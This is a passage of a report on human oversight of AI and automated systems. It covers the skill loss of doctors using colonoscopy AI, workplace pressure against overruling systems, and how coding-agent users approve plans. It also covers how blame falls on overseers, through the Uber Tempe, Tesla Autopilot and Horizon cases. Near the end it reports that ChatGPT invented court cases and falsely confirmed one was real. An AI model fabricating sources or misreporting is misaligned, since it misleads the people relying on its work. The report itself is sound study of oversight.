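The most direct evidence on whether experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

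In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations that the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

| Examinations without AI | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
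| After AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured. If AI caused the drop, these doctors missed adenomas in about six more of every 100 people they examined without AI.

But AI may not have caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers didn't assign examinations at random, so a seasonal change or an existing trend could explain the result. It's also possible that once a centre has AI, its doctors use it for the patients they are most worried about, leaving fewer adenomas to find among the rest. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution.

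Another Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite effect for beginners. It looked back at the work of six doctors and reported better results among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, since one talented trainee could change the result. Still, both findings could be right, because a system that marks growths may teach beginners what to look for, while experts who already know may stop looking so hard.

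Neither study measured how well doctors using AI notice what it misses, which is an overseer's job. Budzyń and colleagues' result is a warning about oversight only because overseeing the AI takes the same skill they measured. A hospital could watch for a decline in that skill by having its doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking their detection rates, much as nuclear plants retest their operators.

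Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study described a related problem, unfamiliarity more than lost skill. One spent a good deal of time working out how the agent's code worked in order to change something as small as a font size. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Even with time and effort, a reviewer new to Go will miss mistakes that an experienced Go programmer would see.

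### What disagreeing costs

Whether workers can overrule an AI system depends partly on what happens to them when they do. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about systems they had used for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and the other five had jobs in which a system scheduled work, allocated resources or recommended decisions.

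The doctors had the most authority. Their systems suggested diagnoses or flagged parts of a scan, and judging and overriding those suggestions was an ordinary part of the job.

The bank workers had the least authority. A system approved or denied each loan, and they had to tell the customer. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one said. Another had seen two friends with very similar finances apply. The system approved one and denied the other, and he could only apologize to the one it denied. Two branch managers knew of customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster, but the system gave them little opportunity to record this or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this arrangement an "accountability-authority asymmetry". In this report's terms, the bank workers' assignment wasn't real, because they were accountable for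 decisions they had no authority over.

The third group could disagree, but they felt pressure not to. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made its recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". At a large chain, someone came in to check whether the staff were following the scheduling system, and nagged them if they weren't. The staff complied for a while and then went back to doing what they preferred.

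A supply chain analyst, giving the other side's view, said that when one worker ignores the system, it "breaks everything for everyone else", because other people's work depends on the same plan. So an employer can have good reasons to ask workers to explain why they ignored the system. The employer could also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing is not the easier choice.

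The workers Lee and colleagues quote describe pressure and awkward conversations, but none describes losing a job or pay for overriding a system. The study has other limits. All the doctors had one kind of system and all the bank workers another, so the doctors' freedom may come from their profession's standing rather than from how their employers set up the AI. The researchers didn't interview the people who had chosen the systems.

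Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years studying workplaces in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that they found employers expected workers to justify AI decisions they hadn't made. Where workers could no longer learn from the people they explained decisions to, this duty tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

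Stronger evidence of penalties comes from Cigna, although it concerns the speed of reviews and not overriding a computer. Debbie Day, a former medical director there, told ProPublica that colleagues used to message her to say they couldn't do a case properly in four minutes, the time a company dashboard listed in early 2022 for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Day said that speed affected raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What we're reading more on Cigna's reviews of claims*. Cigna replied that it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors. If Day is right, doctors could lose money by reading a file carefully, and Cigna was weakening doctors' authority by limiting their time.

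### Where overseers do step in

The same Claude Code users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the agent's plans, which shows that they don't approve everything out of habit. The 39% isn't a count of errors caught, because users may also reject a plan when they have changed their minds. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Commands come by the dozens or hundreds in a day, and their effects may be hard to see.

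Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They also let more sessions run without approving each action. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber. Experienced users seem to have stopped approving every step and started intervening when something looks wrong. They may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction however well they watched.

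A person can interrupt an agent without watching it closely, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the interviews in which developers said they rarely watched their agents. Some of those developers noticed trouble because an agent was taking unusually long, and then stopped it.

Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took much more care when mistakes mattered. They worked out a plan with the agent first and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions in meetings assuming that the developer knew exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm. Both had enough control over their work to decide how much checking it needed.

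People without that freedom may waste their effort. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make. They also wanted a clear description of their job and colleagues to discuss it with. The exercises were short and the groups small, so the findings show what overseers think would help, not whether it would reduce errors.

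Some companies have begun to slow work down deliberately. After serious failures in its online shop, Amazon introduced extra documentation and a second reviewer for high-risk software changes, according to press reports that Passi and Singh cite. Its executives called this "controlled friction". The new steps give reviewers a reason to stop and a colleague to consult, but the second reviewer can approve a change without reading it as easily as the first. Amazon could test whether its reviewers read the changes by planting a faulty one among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many people stop it.

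## Who is blamed when an overseen system fails

When an overseen system fails, the overseer may feel responsible and other people may blame her, whether or not she deserves it. The shift supervisor might lie awake for months over a vessel whose level no instrument showed, and the plant manager might blame her too, although she could not have done better. Another supervisor might approve proposals without reading them, injure somebody, and feel no responsibility because the computer had recommended the change. Researchers can use surveys to measure felt responsibility and attributed blame, but not deserved blame, which depends on what the overseer could have known and done.

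### The moral crumple zone

Elish examines how blame is attributed, mainly in American news coverage and accident reports, and does not address legal liability. Elish argues that automation takes over most of the control of a machine, but the rules don't change who is responsible for it. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even if a computer flies it for nearly the whole journey. Regulators also certify the autopilot separately, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the problem is in the handover, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

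Elish's main example apart from Three Mile Island is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but by then the angle was so extreme that the computer had rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, as if lowering it were a mistake. The two control sticks didn't move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

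The French investigators listed the crew's responses among several causes. American news outlets led with the pilots and mentioned only later that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no sign of this except the patients' pain, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the problem was discovered slowly, and by the time the press reported it, investigators had spent months on it and had already found the manufacturer at fault. A crumple zone is more likely to form straight after a dramatic accident, when reporters know little beyond who was at the controls.

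The argument explains these cases well, but Elish chose them to illustrate it, so they can't show how often the nearest person gets blamed. They also can't show whether observers would still blame that person if the machine alone had made the mistake. Researchers can test this second question with experiments that vary whether the person or the machine made the mistake.

### What overseers feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel when an AI system limits their choices. The 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that got into difficulty, and had seven seconds each time to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first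 nine videos, but every action in the tenth led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. Most of the change came between one action and two. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, though the study was only large enough to detect medium-sized differences reliably and could have missed smaller ones.

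The last drone crash was unavoidable, so nobody deserved blame for it. But people with several options felt more responsible for it than people with only one, apparently just because they had a choice.

A company could exploit this. Suppose the solvent plant's screen had only an "approve" button. After an accident, the supervisor might reasonably say that the decision was never hers. The company then adds a "reject" button that forwards the proposal to the manager who approves everything. The new button doesn't help her prevent accidents, but she may now feel responsible for them. If she tells an investigator so, the investigator could mistake her feeling of guilt for evidence that she was responsible. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Participants in their study could reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing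 could not help the drone.

The study also found that restricting people to one action improved their decisions, which is unsurprising when the AI system is always right. Restricting them to two or four actions produced no significant improvement over six. So the only restriction that clearly made the drone safer was also the one that left people feeling less responsible. In a real control room, it would be better to use the safer drone and acknowledge that the operator isn't making a choice.

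The participants weren't trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. They also rated the responsibility of the AI system and its developer. The paper's abstract reports that ratings of the AI system didn't change between conditions, but its results section reports a significant difference between one option and six.

### How observers divide blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described fatal car accidents to members of the public and studied whom they blamed. In each accident, a person and a machine shared control of the car, one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. This goes against a simple version of Elish's prediction, in which the nearest human is blamed whatever happens.

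When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in its place. This matters especially for overseers, because a failure of oversight almost always looks like two mistakes, the AI system's in proposing a harmful change and the supervisor's in approving it. Observers who don't ask whether the supervisor could have recognised the harm will count her approval as a mistake and blame the AI system less.

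Other experiments found more blame for machines. In four experiments reported in *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation* (2022), Liu and Du had 1,045 people read about crashes of partly automated cars. Participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human driver had, and gave more blame to the automation and its creators. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021) that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for comparable mistakes, even when the situation was harder for the vehicle.

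These results can be reconciled. People seem quite willing to blame a machine, perhaps especially when it crashes while operating alone. They blame it less when a person was supposed to be watching it and also appears to have made a mistake. A company that assigns a token overseer to a faulty system therefore gains some protection that it wouldn't have if the system ran alone. But all of these participants read short descriptions that told them who had made a mistake, which the two sides would spend months arguing about after a real accident.

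### Mock jurors and radiologists

An overseer who disagrees with an AI system risks a different kind of blame. Bernstein and colleagues, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), asked American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They varied whether an AI system had also read the scan and what it had found.

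| What participants read about the AI | Found against the radiologist, brain bleed | Found against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system was used | 56% | 65% |
| The AI system missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI system found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants judged the mistake more harshly if the AI system had found the problem, but were not significantly more lenient if the AI system had also missed it. In the brain-bleed case, they judged the mistake less harshly when they were told how often the AI system raised false alarms, which suggests that many had assumed its warnings were nearly always right.

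A radiologist who dismisses an AI system's warning without looking at the image again may deserve some extra blame, because she has ignored information. But if most of the system's warnings are false, a careful radiologist will dismiss many of them and occasionally be wrong, and a jury will see only the case she got wrong.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 mock jurors a case in which an AI system advised a doctor on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, jurors judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting advice to depart from standard care.

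Both studies measured the blame participants assigned, but neither asked them to divide it between the doctor and the AI system's developer, so the studies can't show whether jurors would have preferred to blame the developer. Their findings still give overseers a reason to go along with an AI system even when nobody at work penalises them for overruling it, because jurors may penalise them later.

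### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Before prosecutors had charged anyone, Elish already saw a moral crumple zone forming. Television stations had repeatedly shown footage of Vasquez looking down and then gasping, and the local police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault.

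*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, states that the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 110 metres away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and had designed its own system to leave hard braking to the driver when a collision was imminent. The driver, Vasquez, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

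The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She had been looking towards her mobile phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the crash. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. It also said that prolonged distraction is a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber had recently reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Its cameras recorded each driver, but its managers rarely looked at the recordings.

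By law, the NTSB investigates causes and doesn't assign blame, which is left to prosecutors. The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before, so Polk, a prosecutor from another county, took over the charging decision (Polk, 2019). According to Insurance Journal (2019), Polk found "no basis" for holding Uber criminally liable and recommended that the police look further into the driver's conduct. Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and that the judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

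Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said that the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone, and that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided between these accounts.

Elish was right about who would be blamed, but it doesn't follow that Vasquez was blameless. She had a working brake pedal and steering wheel, a view of a lit road, and probably enough time to act. The NTSB found no fault with her licence or training. In these respects she was more like the operators at Peach Bottom than those at Longford. As at Peach Bottom, the job was dull, which is a good excuse for a wandering mind but a weaker one for looking at a phone, whichever phone it was.

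The main unfairness was in how the blame was shared. Uber's managers decided to switch off the Volvo's braking, remove the second employee and leave the recordings unwatched. They had weeks to think about these decisions, and no criminal court examined any of them.

### A driver and Tesla share the fault

A civil jury can divide blame in a way that a criminal court usually can't. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

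The plaintiffs argued at trial that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

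Jurors thus placed most of the blame on the nearest human, as Elish's argument would suggest, but Tesla fared far worse financially. With a third of the fault, it owes about $243 million, made up of $42.6 million as its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla appealed, and its supporters have cited McGee's share of the blame. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or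 at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

McGee deserved much of the blame. He could have left the phone on the floor, and he did not need to understand Autopilot to know that he should watch the road. Tesla was responsible for what it had led drivers to believe and for where it let them use the system. The jury may have divided the fault wrongly, but it had to consider both McGee and Tesla. In Tempe, the prosecutor decided not to charge Uber, so the driver was the only defendant. Some of what looks like a human tendency to blame the nearest person may come from legal procedure.

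### The Horizon prosecutions

The clearest example of undeserved blame involves an ordinary accounting program. From 2000, Britain's Post Office required the sub-postmasters who ran its branches to use Horizon, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. At the end of each trading period, the sub-postmaster had to complete a statement of the branch's accounts, in effect vouching for Horizon's figures, before the branch could start the next period.

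The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes what happened if the Horizon system showed more cash than there was in the till. Sub-postmasters could not dispute the figure in the system. They could telephone a helpline, but the Post Office then treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt. They had to pay it at once or from future earnings, and expected to lose their jobs otherwise. Sub-postmasters had to prove that a shortfall wasn't their responsibility.

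They had almost no way to do so. A High Court judge found in 2019 that Horizon had contained 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of which had caused lasting effects. Horizon didn't alert sub-postmasters to them. Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records remotely, and the change would look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. Fujitsu also held a complete record of every key pressed in every branch, which could have settled many disputes. The Post Office had a contractual right to this record but avoided the time and expense of getting it, and used less reliable summaries instead.

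Competence didn't help either. Mr Latif, a witness who trained other sub-postmasters on Horizon, moved £2,000 between two terminals by the usual steps, and the money vanished from the system. The Post Office told the court that this could not have happened, but the judge believed Mr Latif. In another case, the Post Office's parent company sent engineers to a branch that had reported sales nobody had made. The engineers saw the phantom sales themselves, but Fujitsu still blamed the sales on staff mistakes.

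The Post Office's own documents suggest why it kept blaming people. A note from about 2010 on a bug affecting around 40 branches warned that telling them about it could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". In the same year, a senior manager considered an independent review and advised that any sign of doubt about the system would halt all prosecutions. This fits Elish's description of a person who protects a technology's reputation, except that the Post Office knowingly used people this way for years, whereas Elish's examples mostly come from early news reports.

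The Post Office also brought the prosecutions itself. Criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence. The 42 people in the Hamilton appeals had pleaded guilty to or been found guilty of theft, fraud or false accounting, and many had gone to prison.

Some subpostmasters had knowingly signed false accounts. They couldn't pay a shortfall they didn't believe was real, and the branch couldn't keep trading until the books balanced. They chose to sign, but the only alternatives the Post Office had left them were paying money they might not owe or losing their livelihood. Any blame they deserve for lying is much less than they would deserve for theft, and it doesn't extend to the missing money.

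The appeal judges quashed 39 of the 42 convictions, according to a later Court of Appeal judgment (2021). They rejected the other three appeals because they decided those prosecutions hadn't depended on Horizon's figures. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions. About 1,000 people had been wrongly convicted, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, and a public inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them.

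The inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate (reported in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Five more volumes will cover who knew what and when. In July 2026 the inquiry's chair said they were still some months from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He had to warn everyone he planned to criticise and consider their replies. The police were waiting for the final report before recommending any charges, according to a journalist's blog (Post Office Scandal, 2026, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*). The people under criticism are getting a careful hearing and access to the evidence against them, which the sub-postmasters should also have had.

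An AI system could put its overseers in the same position even without such bugs. If the solvent company keeps the command log and the supervisor sees only the AI system's messages, she can't prove that a change was not hers. Giving her a copy of the log would cost very little.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Language models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names, dates and quotations, and lawyers have cited them in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury lawsuit against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and put several such cases into a brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

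Neither lawyer could have known how ChatGPT arrived at its answers, just as the supervisor can't know how her AI system arrives at a proposal. They didn't need to, because they could look up the cases it cited. If a brief cites ten cases and each takes three minutes to find, the check takes half an hour, and a lawyer usually has days. They had years of training in this task, and nobody would have punished them for deleting a citation. By signing, they told the court that somebody had checked the citations.

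Schwartz had some excuse at first. ChatGPT was only a few months old, he said he hadn't realised that it could make cases up, and his firm's legal database had limited coverage of federal decisions. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it said yes. But he could still have asked a colleague, visited a library or left the cases out. He no longer had that excuse once the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca kept defending the cases for weeks and gave the court supposed texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge indicated that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake straight away.

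LoDuca's position is the closest to an overseer's. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so LoDuca signed work that he had neither done nor checked. He could have prevented the harm by reading it, even though he was the nearest human in Elish's sense and a reporter could describe him as taking the blame for a machine.

Courts in several countries have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. In England, a solicitor's evidence in a claim against Qatar National Bank relied on 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. His client had done the research with AI tools, and he had trusted it. The High Court considered this case together with another in June 2025. It referred the solicitor and a junior barrister from the other case to their regulators, and also questioned how the barrister had been supervised. The judges said the profession's existing guidance on AI was not enough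 on its own. They said people in charge, such as heads of chambers and managing partners, must take practical steps to make sure lawyers who use AI understand and meet their duties to the court. The court will ask whether they have done so at future hearings of this kind.
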